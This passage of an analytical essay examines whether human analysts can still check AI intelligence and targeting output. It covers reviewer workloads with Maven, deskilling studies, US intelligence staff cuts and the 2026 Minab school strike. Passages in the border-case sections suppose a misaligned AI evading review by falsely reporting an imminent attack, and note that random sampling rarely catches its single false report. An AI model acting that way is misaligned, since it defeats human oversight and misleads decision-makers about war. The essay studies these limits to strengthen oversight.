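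Rosbach and colleagues also mention that time pressure in a hospital usually comes from the number of cases, rather than from a countdown on a screen as in the laboratory. Intelligence staff face the same kind of pressure when an AI produces more than they can read.

### Two conditions for a check

A faction can check its AI's output only if it meets two conditions:

- its reviewers have enough working time in total for the volume of output;
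- one independent assessment takes less time than remains before the decision.

Neither depends on psychology. Perfectly attentive reviewers with no automation bias would still fail if either condition did not hold.

In an invented example, twenty reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, which gives 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, of reviewing a day. If the AI produces 1,000 items a day, they have 14.4 minutes for each. If it produces 5,000, they have 2.9 minutes.

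In 2.9 minutes, a reviewer might confirm that a picture shows a missile launcher. An independent assessment takes longer because the reviewer has to go back to the raw material and consider other explanations. The last column of the table is based on an assumed two hours for each assessment.

| Items a day (illustration) | Time for each item with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed to spend 14.4 minutes on each | Reviewers needed to spend two hours on each |
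|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 20 | 167 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 100 | 834 |

These numbers overstate the time reviewers would have, because they assume no breaks and a steady flow of work. In a crisis, items arrive unevenly. If 1,000 of the day's items arrived in one hour and all 20 reviewers were on duty, they would have 1.2 minutes for each.

A faction can check a random sample of items instead of all of them. If each item takes two hours, the original 20 reviewers could assess 120 a day. Over a few weeks, this would give a good estimate of how often the AI makes ordinary mistakes. Sampling is much weaker protection against a single false report from a misaligned AI, because a sample of 120 out of 5,000 has only a 2.4% chance of including that report.

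Reviewers could instead focus on the items with the most serious consequences, which makes more sense if the danger is a single false warning of war. But if the AI decides which items those are, the reviewers again depend on its selection and may never see the ones it wrongly ranked as unimportant.

### The Maven figures

The volumes in the example match reported figures for the Maven Smart System, an AI platform that the US military uses to find and process targets. According to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist and author cited by GZERO Media (2026), Maven draws on more than 179 streams of data. She says it could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards.

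The staffing figure comes from a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which Kahn and colleagues cite in their West Point paper. With Maven, 20 people in the corps performed about as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which needed more than 2,000 support staff.

The two reports show that output can grow fivefold within a short period, and that such a system appeals partly because it needs fewer people. If output grows and staff shrinks in the same organisation, people have less time to check each item. Neither report supports the conclusion that 20 people now have 2.9 minutes to check each of 5,000 targets. The corps achieved its result before the jump to 5,000, and that number is how many targets the system can process, not how many people reviewed or the military attacked. Maven also has users outside that one team.

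Manson's account suggests that human checking has already weakened. She describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the system had chosen them. One soldier's experience cannot show how common this is. The military says that commanders always make the final decision, but Manson says the work behind those decisions now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify it.

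Processing targets is also a different job from assessing a threat. Processing a target often means answering a narrow question, such as whether an object is a launcher and where it is. Assessing a threat means judging what a rival government intends, and an agency might issue only a few serious warnings in a week. On paper, twenty analysts would have plenty of time to check each one. But each warning rests on thousands or millions of intercepts and pictures that software has already sorted, so the analysts would still have too much material to check.

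### Why more staff may not help

Hiring more analysts can fix a shortage of total hours, but it helps much less when a single assessment takes too long. In the border case, the analyst needs two days and has six hours. Colleagues could divide the archive between them and search it faster, but some steps have to happen in order. For example, a message has to be translated before anyone can assess it. At the end, at least one person has to understand how all the evidence fits together. If the answer depends on a new satellite photograph of the depots, extra analysts won't make it arrive sooner.

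The time available for checking also starts when the analyst receives the assessment, not when the AI finishes it. It must end early enough for the president to read a different view and act on it. Together, these limits can take up much of a six-hour window.

A faction could therefore double its number of analysts and still be unable to check its most urgent warnings. It would help more to prepare before a crisis, for example by having people keep a regularly updated record of where the neighbour stores its shells. Analysts would then do the slow part of the assessment when there is no deadline.

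### Who sets the deadline?

Some deadlines are physical, so no change to staffing or procedure can extend them. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) uses nuclear early warning as an example. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and in that time a state must detect it, judge whether the warning is real and decide how to respond.

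A rival's speed can also set the deadline for checking. If a check takes ten hours and a rival needs a full day between ordering an attack and carrying it out, a defender that learns of the order at once has time to check. If AI planning cuts the rival's time to six hours, the same check finishes after the attack. The defender may then decide to act without checking, which gives the rival a faster opponent and a reason to cut its own checks.

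Kahn and colleagues write that the need for faster decisions could lead officers to hand authority to AI systems that they know make errors. The United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI in their command structures. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but none of them was facing a rival who could make decisions faster.

AI can shorten a rival's planning and choice of targets before an attack, but trucks still have to carry fuel to the border and reservists still have to report for duty. Warning time may therefore shrink much less for a ground invasion than for a missile strike or a cyberattack. A faction that always prepares for the fastest possible attack will skip checks that it had time to make.

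Commanders can also create the shortage themselves by pressing staff for more output. Amoroso and colleagues call this induced scarcity, and take their example from press investigations of Israel's use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. An unnamed source told the investigators that the targeting division had gone from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Staff said that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it.

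The 20-second figure is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that soldiers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. On either account, people set the standard and could have set a different one.

In the border case, the president must decide by morning because the AI has reported that an attack will come within two days. If that assessment is false, so is the urgency, but the urgency prevents anyone from checking it. A misaligned AI could avoid scrutiny simply by reporting that an attack was close, and an honest mistake would have the same effect. Before asking whether the whole assessment is right, the analyst could spend her six hours on the smaller question of what would happen if the president waited another day.

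### Can faster AI give people more time?

Speed can also help. If software does the slow work of collecting and sorting information, people have more time left for judgement. Supporters of AI in nuclear early warning argue that when less than 30 minutes are available, every minute the system saves on reading sensor data gives a leader another minute to think.

Amoroso and colleagues reply that checking the AI could use up the time it saves. Tests measure how often the system is right on average, so even a system with a good test record could be wrong about the missiles on the screen now. AI can make mistakes that no person would make, and its reasoning is often hard to follow, so a leader would need to confirm the warning by other means. If the AI cut detection time from ten minutes to one but confirming its answer took an extra twelve, the leader would have three minutes less to decide.

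Those figures are invented, and the outcome depends on them. Leaders had to confirm warnings from older systems too, so only the additional checking time should be subtracted from the time the AI saves. If a separate radar crew can confirm the launch while the AI is still working, that additional time may be close to zero. The argument by Amoroso and colleagues is therefore a reason to measure how long verification takes before relying on the time saved, but it does not prove that AI always makes the process slower.

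A trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada suggests how much time AI can save in military planning. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that an AI produced plans there in less than a minute, and that evaluators rated 97% of them workable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and evaluators rated only 48% of their plans workable. The trial lasted two weeks, and the vendor had cleaned up the data before the software processed it. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

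A headquarters could give those 18 minutes to its planners to look for what the machine had missed. It could instead ask for twenty times as many plans, or act 18 minutes sooner. Only the first use strengthens human checking, and competition with a fast rival favours the other two.

Richards and Arrington want headquarters to shrink the staff who produce information and largely keep those who coordinate it and answer for it. Smaller staffs are easier to disperse and harder for an enemy to find. They also warn that a headquarters with too few experts may not survive a broken network link or the loss of a section chief. Intelligence synthesis, in which people turn raw reports into a judgement, is among the work they would cut most. Cutting those jobs gains a headquarters time but leaves fewer people to use it for checking the AI.

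## How does an analyst corps lose the ability to work without AI?

A headquarters can lose the ability to check its AI even if it keeps all its analysts' posts. When AI does the analysis, experienced analysts can get out of practice, and new ones may never learn to do the work themselves. Researchers call both of these deskilling.

These losses take different amounts of time to repair. An analyst who used to tell exercises from mobilisations may need only some practice to do it again. One who never learned needs years of work and a teacher. To restore a lost post, an agency needs a budget and a recruit with a security clearance, who must then spend the same years learning.

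The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the original argument about deskilling in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which drew on the control of industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People keep a skill by using it, so operators who only watch get worse at the job, yet they have to take over when it is hardest.

Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and relied on skills that later operators would never have a chance to learn. An organisation can therefore automate for years without apparent harm, as long as its older staff stay. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in.

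### Experts who get out of practice

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI aid for detecting adenomas, and doctors then did some examinations with it and others without it. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied whether the doctors had become worse at examinations without the aid. Zhou (2025) describes the study's design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

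The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

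The study has several weaknesses. It did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

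A faction at war would still worry about a change of habit. An analyst who no longer looks for what the AI left out will miss the artillery shells in the border case, even if she still knows how to look. But she could probably regain the habit faster than a lost skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. But a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. In the trial, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI aid, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

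| Examinations in which doctors found a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up the AI than before using it. The less experienced doctors improved while they had it, but that improvement did not clearly last.

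The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and most then did dozens or hundreds without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once people go back to working alone. An average over the whole last phase could also hide a dip that lasted a few weeks. And the AI had made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

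A faction whose AI fails during a crisis would be closer to the Polish case. Its analysts would have to work without a system they had used the day before, and they would not have a few hundred routine cases to get back into practice.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than analysts have. In 2014, Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out which step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call aviation the best-established model of how automation affects skill. If that model applies to intelligence, analysts have reason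 to worry, because their work is almost entirely the kind of thinking that the pilots found difficult.

Still, Margondai and colleagues describe the evidence on deskilling as contested. People also predicted that pocket calculators would erode students' skills, but reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved them. Generative AI could be different because a language model can also do the reasoning that a calculator leaves to the student. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

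### Juniors who never learn

Randomised experiments provide firmer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading the code, finding errors in it and explaining the ideas behind it. The people who had used AI scored 17% lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

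The quiz covered the skills people need to supervise AI-written code, so the participants had missed a chance to learn how to check the assistant's work. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were new only to this library. An experienced Russia analyst whose agency reassigns her to cover Iran would be in much the same position.

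Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and found six patterns of use. In three of them, people left most of the thinking to the assistant, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, people asked for explanations or asked about the concepts, and averages ranged from 65% to 86%. But participants chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may have been stronger learners to begin with.

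*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had an AI that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

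That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. A second experiment therefore tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI had led people to expect immediate answers, so they were less willing to work through a problem. An analyst with the same expectation might give up on the archive after a few hundred pictures, before reaching the depots.

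In the second experiment, the harm was again mostly among people who had asked for answers, who solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as those who had never had the AI. Liu and colleagues also describe a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with AI did worse without it later, though a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people likewise developed less skill when AI replaced their own reasoning.

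An agency could give its trainees an AI tutor that withholds answers so that they have to think. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that such designs may preserve learning, but that it is harder to make people better at unaided work than they would be without any AI. Such a tutor is also slower to use, and an intelligence agency at war wants its reports the same day, so it will usually choose an AI that writes them.

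The loss may go unnoticed for a long time. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the usual data on AI adoption show how people use skills they already have, but little about whether the next generation is acquiring them. If an agency counts finished reports, a trainee who understands her subject and one who copies from the AI can look equally productive.

Tests without AI can distinguish people who have built a skill from those who never did. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, signs that AI had replaced practice were associated with slower growth in skill. This pattern did not appear among users who had reached elite contests that forbid AI. The researchers think that qualifying for these contests filters out people who never built the skill. The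 data are observational, so other differences between the groups could also explain the result.

### Why the evidence on analysts is thin

None of these studies tested intelligence analysts. In *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, published by Just Security, a former US deputy assistant secretary of defense warned that generative AI could weaken critical thinking among national-security staff, but relied on research about office workers, essay writers and endoscopists.

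Fact-checking experiments are somewhat closer to analysts' work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one that lasted several weeks. People were more accurate while they had AI help, but when they judged new items without it immediately afterwards, their accuracy declined from week to week.

Analysts might be more vulnerable to losing their skills than doctors or programmers because they get so little feedback. A doctor can learn from a laboratory test whether a growth was an adenoma, and a programmer finds out quickly when a program crashes. An analyst who judged that a neighbour was only holding an exercise may never learn whether its leaders had considered an attack. With so little feedback, analysts find it hard to acquire a skill and just as hard to notice that they are losing it.

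In June 2026, a researcher at the US government's National Intelligence University described the danger more specifically. Junior analysts learn to think about a problem partly by discussing it with their mentors. If an AI answers their questions and tidies their drafts, these conversations become rarer, even though nobody decided to end them. The researcher also worried that AI would steer analysts towards the most common interpretation, leaving fewer rival views to discuss.

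The argument is based on how analysts work and has no measurements to support it, but the border case shows how this could happen. A senior colleague reading a draft about fuel trucks and cancelled leave might ask where the shells are. The junior analyst who wrote it doesn't know, goes to find out, and remembers to ask the next time. If the AI produces a polished draft at once, she may not show it to the colleague until it is ready to sign.

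### Posts that disappear

A government can remove experienced intelligence staff quickly, as the United States recently did. ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, had about 2,000 employees in January 2025. That August, its director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a 40% cut that would save more than $700 million a year, according to AP's *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office*. About 1,300 people remained when she left in June 2026.

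Her temporary successor, Bill Pulte, went further. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that ODNI was down to little more than half its original size (*U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*). On 28 July, Pulte announced a 30% reduction. He called the latest round of terminations the fifth and "near final" one but did not say how many people it affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

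These figures overstate the loss of skill. Many of ODNI's staff are on loan from the CIA and other agencies, and most of the 200 who left that summer went back to their home agencies, where they could still do intelligence work. But the government lost their work in a central office that compares the agencies' assessments.

The damage was greatest at the National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that writes assessments for all the agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* reported that about 20 of its people had left or lost their posts, including senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia, China and Europe. The post of principal deputy intelligence officer for Russia had been vacant since the previous year. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, put the number of dismissals at 21 or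 more. They are strong critics of the administration, but their account broadly agrees with the Inquirer's. The National Counterterrorism Center, ODNI's largest component, had kept most of its staff.

The Council had already lost some of its standing. In 2025 it concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, which undercut President Trump's legal case for deporting alleged members. According to Curlee and Feinberg, Gabbard's chief of staff pressed the Council's chair to "rethink" the assessment, and Gabbard removed the chair when he refused. An analyst who saw this might hesitate to contradict an AI whose answer the president liked.

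#### Did AI cause the cuts?

The people who made or supported the cuts gave other reasons. Gabbard called ODNI bloated and accused the intelligence agencies of leaks and political abuse. Trump said holdovers from earlier administrations should not be there. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, had long wanted a smaller office and proposed a limit of 650 full-time staff. A source told CBS News that those who left had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*).

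Critics dispute these reasons, but they do not blame AI either. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst and a co-author of *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that ODNI looked like an easy target for punishing the "deep state", Trump's term for officials he believes are working against him. Some critics of the method shared the aim of shrinking the office. John Sipher, who spent 28 years at the CIA, said a smaller office made sense but "this isn't the way to do it".

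The CIA's cuts also began as part of a wider effort to shrink the government. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the agency would lose about 1,200 posts over several years, partly through reduced hiring and early retirement. This avoids mass dismissals but leaves fewer experienced staff to train a smaller number of recruits. *La CIA en crisis*, published by Argentina's DefOnline in September 2026, described the agency as rapidly losing the people who had built its networks of human sources while Washington bet on AI. Their departure threatens a different part of analytic capacity, because human sources supply raw information that no software has selected.

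Meanwhile, the CIA has been expanding its use of AI. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved in writing it. Defense One reports only that AI generated the report, which leaves open whether an analyst chose the question or checked the text.

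Ellis expects the planned AI "coworkers" to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Within a decade, he wants officers to manage teams of AI agents. He said the coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking for them. But they would help with key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards, and junior analysts learn to think by doing that work themselves.

There is no public evidence that the CIA has replaced analysts with AI, but the cuts and the new tools could still reinforce each other. A manager who has lost a third of a team for political reasons still has as many intercepts to read, and can use AI to read them. After a few years, the manager may find it hard to argue that the missing analysts were necessary.

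Governments can reverse some cuts. Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, wanted to return ODNI to "traditional" functions such as coordinating the agencies, according to a New York Times report summarised in Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026). By November he was asking some former staff to come back. NBC News, quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), reported that he was focusing on people who had returned to their home agencies. Recalling an analyst from another agency is much easier than training a new one, so the effort will probably work best where the government had moved its experts rather than lost them.

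### The dispute over Unit 8200

Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, may have given up expertise for technology. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that, before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, the unit had shifted its emphasis from Arabic specialists to engineers. Critics inside the military told the newspaper that the shift had made it harder for analysts to warn senior commanders.

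Other reporting suggests that Israel had the expertise it needed. According to The New York Times, Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for the attack more than a year in advance. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The analyst had the skill, the information and months to spare, but lacked one of the five requirements for an independent check, the standing to be heard. In its own investigation, published in 2025, the Israeli military put much of the blame on a long-held belief that Hamas did not want a full-scale war.

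Both accounts can be true, because an organisation that prizes engineers may listen less to its regional experts. But the public record does not show that an AI gave Israel the wrong answer, or that more Arabic specialists would have changed the colonel's mind. The case is better evidence that a side can ignore the experts it still has than that Israel had run out of them.

### What war adds

Peacetime habits and budgets can wear down an analyst corps over years, and war can do it faster. When fighting starts, commanders move analysts to the most urgent work, often finding targets, where the results are easy to count. An analyst who spent fifteen years studying one army's logistics may spend the war as a novice, confirming the positions of another army's launchers, while nobody does her old job.

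The analysts who stay at their desks get tired. The rising workload in the Polish clinics may have been one reason doctors found fewer adenomas, and a headquarters at war can keep people on long shifts for months. A tired analyst still has her skills, but she is more likely to accept an answer already on the screen.

Training tends to suffer because the best teachers are also the most useful staff. In the winter of 1942–43, Germany's air force took instructors and aircraft from its flying schools to supply the army surrounded at Stalingrad. Later it ran short of fuel for training. By 1944, according to figures the historian Williamson Murray collected, its new pilots had at most about half as many flying hours as their British and American opponents. Each decision helped with an emergency, but together they left Germany with pilots who died before they could become skilled. A headquarters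 that sends its instructors back to the watch floor could likewise end up with poorly trained analysts.

Enemies also kill analysts. Headquarters and intelligence buildings are obvious targets, and regional experts are so few that a single missile could kill most of the people who understand a particular rival. Other analysts may flee the country or go home when their term of service ends. When senior analysts die, juniors also lose the people who would have trained them.

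War can also build skill. Analysts get far more practice than in peacetime, and they learn within days whether they were right. The United States created much of its analytic profession during the Second World War, when its new intelligence service recruited hundreds of scholars, including Sherman Kent. But those recruits learned because they had to do the work themselves. If AI does most of the analysis, analysts may miss out on that practice while still facing the exhaustion and casualties of war.

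### An illustration of how skill could collapse

A simple model shows how these pressures might interact. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real analyst corps. Let S be the corps' skill at working without AI, from 0 for none to 1 for the most it could have. Let p be the share of analytic work that people do without AI. Skill then changes over time according to this equation:

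dS/dt = g·p·S(1 − S) − d·S

The first part describes learning. The constant g is how fast people learn when they do all the work themselves. The model multiplies it by p because people learn only from work they do without AI, and by S because juniors learn from skilled seniors. The factor (1 − S) slows learning as the corps approaches its maximum. The second part describes losses at a rate of d a year as people forget, retire or leave.

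Skill stops changing when learning equals losses, which happens at S = 1 − d/(g·p) if that value is above zero. Suppose g is 1.25 a year and d is 0.25. Skill then settles at 0.8 if people do all the work without AI and at 0.6 if they do half of it without AI, so a corps can hand over a good deal of work and remain fairly capable. But if p, the share of work done without AI, falls below 0.2, learning cannot keep up with losses and skill declines towards zero.

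The last column of the table supposes that a war doubles the yearly losses, through casualties, reassignment and cancelled training.

| Share of work done without AI (p) | Where skill settles in peacetime (d = 0.25) | Where skill settles in wartime (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

In wartime the threshold rises from 20% to 40%. A corps that does 30% of its work without AI is weak but stable in peacetime. Once the war begins, that share becomes unsustainable, even if nobody decides to use more AI. If the faction also responds to its losses by handing more work to AI, p falls while d rises.

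The decline can be slow enough to overlook. If a corps with a skill of 0.8 cuts its unaided work to 10% in peacetime, its skill takes about three and a half years to fall to 0.4. If the AI is performing well, the officials who made the change may have left their posts before anyone needs the skill. With wartime losses, the same fall takes a little over a year and a half.

Recovery is slow because few people are left who can teach the others. A corps that has fallen to 0.1 needs about two years to reach 0.4 and nearly four to reach 0.7, even if it does all its work without AI and loses people only at the peacetime rate. A corps that has fallen to 0.01 needs more than two additional years to get back to 0.1. A faction that discovers the problem during a crisis cannot wait that long.

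The model's exact thresholds depend entirely on its invented numbers, and some of its assumptions are too pessimistic. It assumes that analysts learn nothing from work done with AI, but the programmers who asked for explanations learned a good deal. It also assumes that all teaching comes from inside the corps, but universities, retired analysts and allied services could provide some. Even a small, steady amount of outside teaching would keep skill from falling to zero.

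Other assumptions are too optimistic. The model uses one average for the whole corps, so a faction could have a decent average even with no one left who understands the neighbour's artillery. The model also covers only skill, one of the five requirements for an independent check.

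## What happened to human checking in the 2026 war against Iran?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had the building on a target list as part of a naval base, although an American analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed.

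The United States therefore had someone with the skill to see the mistake, and nearly seven years to correct it. Most of what the public knows about why the mistake wasn't corrected comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. In late October 2026 the Pentagon had still not published its own investigation.

### What the AI did

US forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a single program in which staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, in minutes instead of hours or days. The system can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and recommend fuel and munitions. Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents for it. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder) reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000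 targets on the first day, and that US forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days of the war.

These figures do not mean that AI found the school. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The compound in Minab was probably a "deliberate target", which people choose in advance. It would have come from a list that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, has compiled over decades. CENTCOM declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a part in the strike.

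### A school on a target list

In satellite images from 2013, the building was part of a base belonging to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 it was separate from the base, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting from 凤凰网, describes commercial images from 2018 that showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The school was publicly known, and Reuters later found it in Iranian business listings.

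The American analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the problem to old infrastructure. The target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in data. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

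Other reviewers looked at the building several times after that, but nobody updated the entry. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target (Kaine, 2026). If the reviewers began with an entry that called the site a naval base, they may have looked only for signs that the base was still there. Repeated reviews of that kind can make an entry look more reliable without adding new evidence.

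The New York Times reported that the military used seven-year-old pictures. These would date from about 2019, when the building had already been separate from the base for at least three years and had a football pitch. The age of the pictures therefore can't fully explain the mistake. Either they did not show these details clearly, or people looked at them and still saw a base.

The military had another chance to catch the error shortly before the war. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, a CNN report from July, that senior commanders received warnings from databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. The commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored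 intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets and repeatedly indicated that the old intelligence needed to be verified again.

People would normally also review each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. According to Albergotti, a reviewer who noticed something odd could ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images in detail. But reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to ask. It is unclear whether anyone did.

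At least two missiles hit the school and a neighbouring pharmacy late that morning. Staff had announced that the school was closing because of the war, but many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children. Just Security identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no country in the war other than the United States is known to operate.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children. In April the local Iranian prosecutor put the total at 156, including 120 pupils, and withdrew an earlier figure of 168. The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported at least 175 deaths in March. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission also counted 157 dead and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war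 crime.

### Was it the data, the commanders or the AI?

In March a preliminary military inquiry concluded that US forces were probably responsible for the school strike. It attributed the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the target database. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that they did not yet know who had failed to verify the data, according to the paper's report, carried by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

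Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build target lists, saying analysts had missed subtle changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The 2019 note suggests the failure to update the database mattered more, since at least one analyst did see the change. Albergotti argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human-led systems, and even an internet search might have revealed the school. That is plausible, but he bases his account of the procedure largely on how the military usually chooses targets and offers little direct evidence about this strike.

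CNN's sources shifted more of the blame to commanders. If commanders had seen the alerts, they knew that some of their data was dangerously old and accepted the risk. Still, they could not have learned from an alert about an entry's age that the building was a school. That information was in the analyst's note, which never reached them. Verifying the entry again would have made up for the missing note, because someone would have had to look at a recent picture.

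General warnings may do little good, as with the "Verify" labels in Skitka's experiment. If thousands of entries in the database carried the same alert, commanders may have come to treat it as routine. They could also have dealt with the alert much earlier, because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war and the building was not going to move. Commanders may have wanted to surprise the forces at the base, which would explain some haste on the day but not the failure to check the list in the preceding months.

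In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review of the strike. Officials involved in the review said that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline overstates the finding, since overreliance on AI was only one of the four causes they named.

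The most specific claim about AI is that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about possible targets. 凤凰网 reported that a Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. If both statements are accurate, the staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir says it was not responsible for. They could then have made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound.

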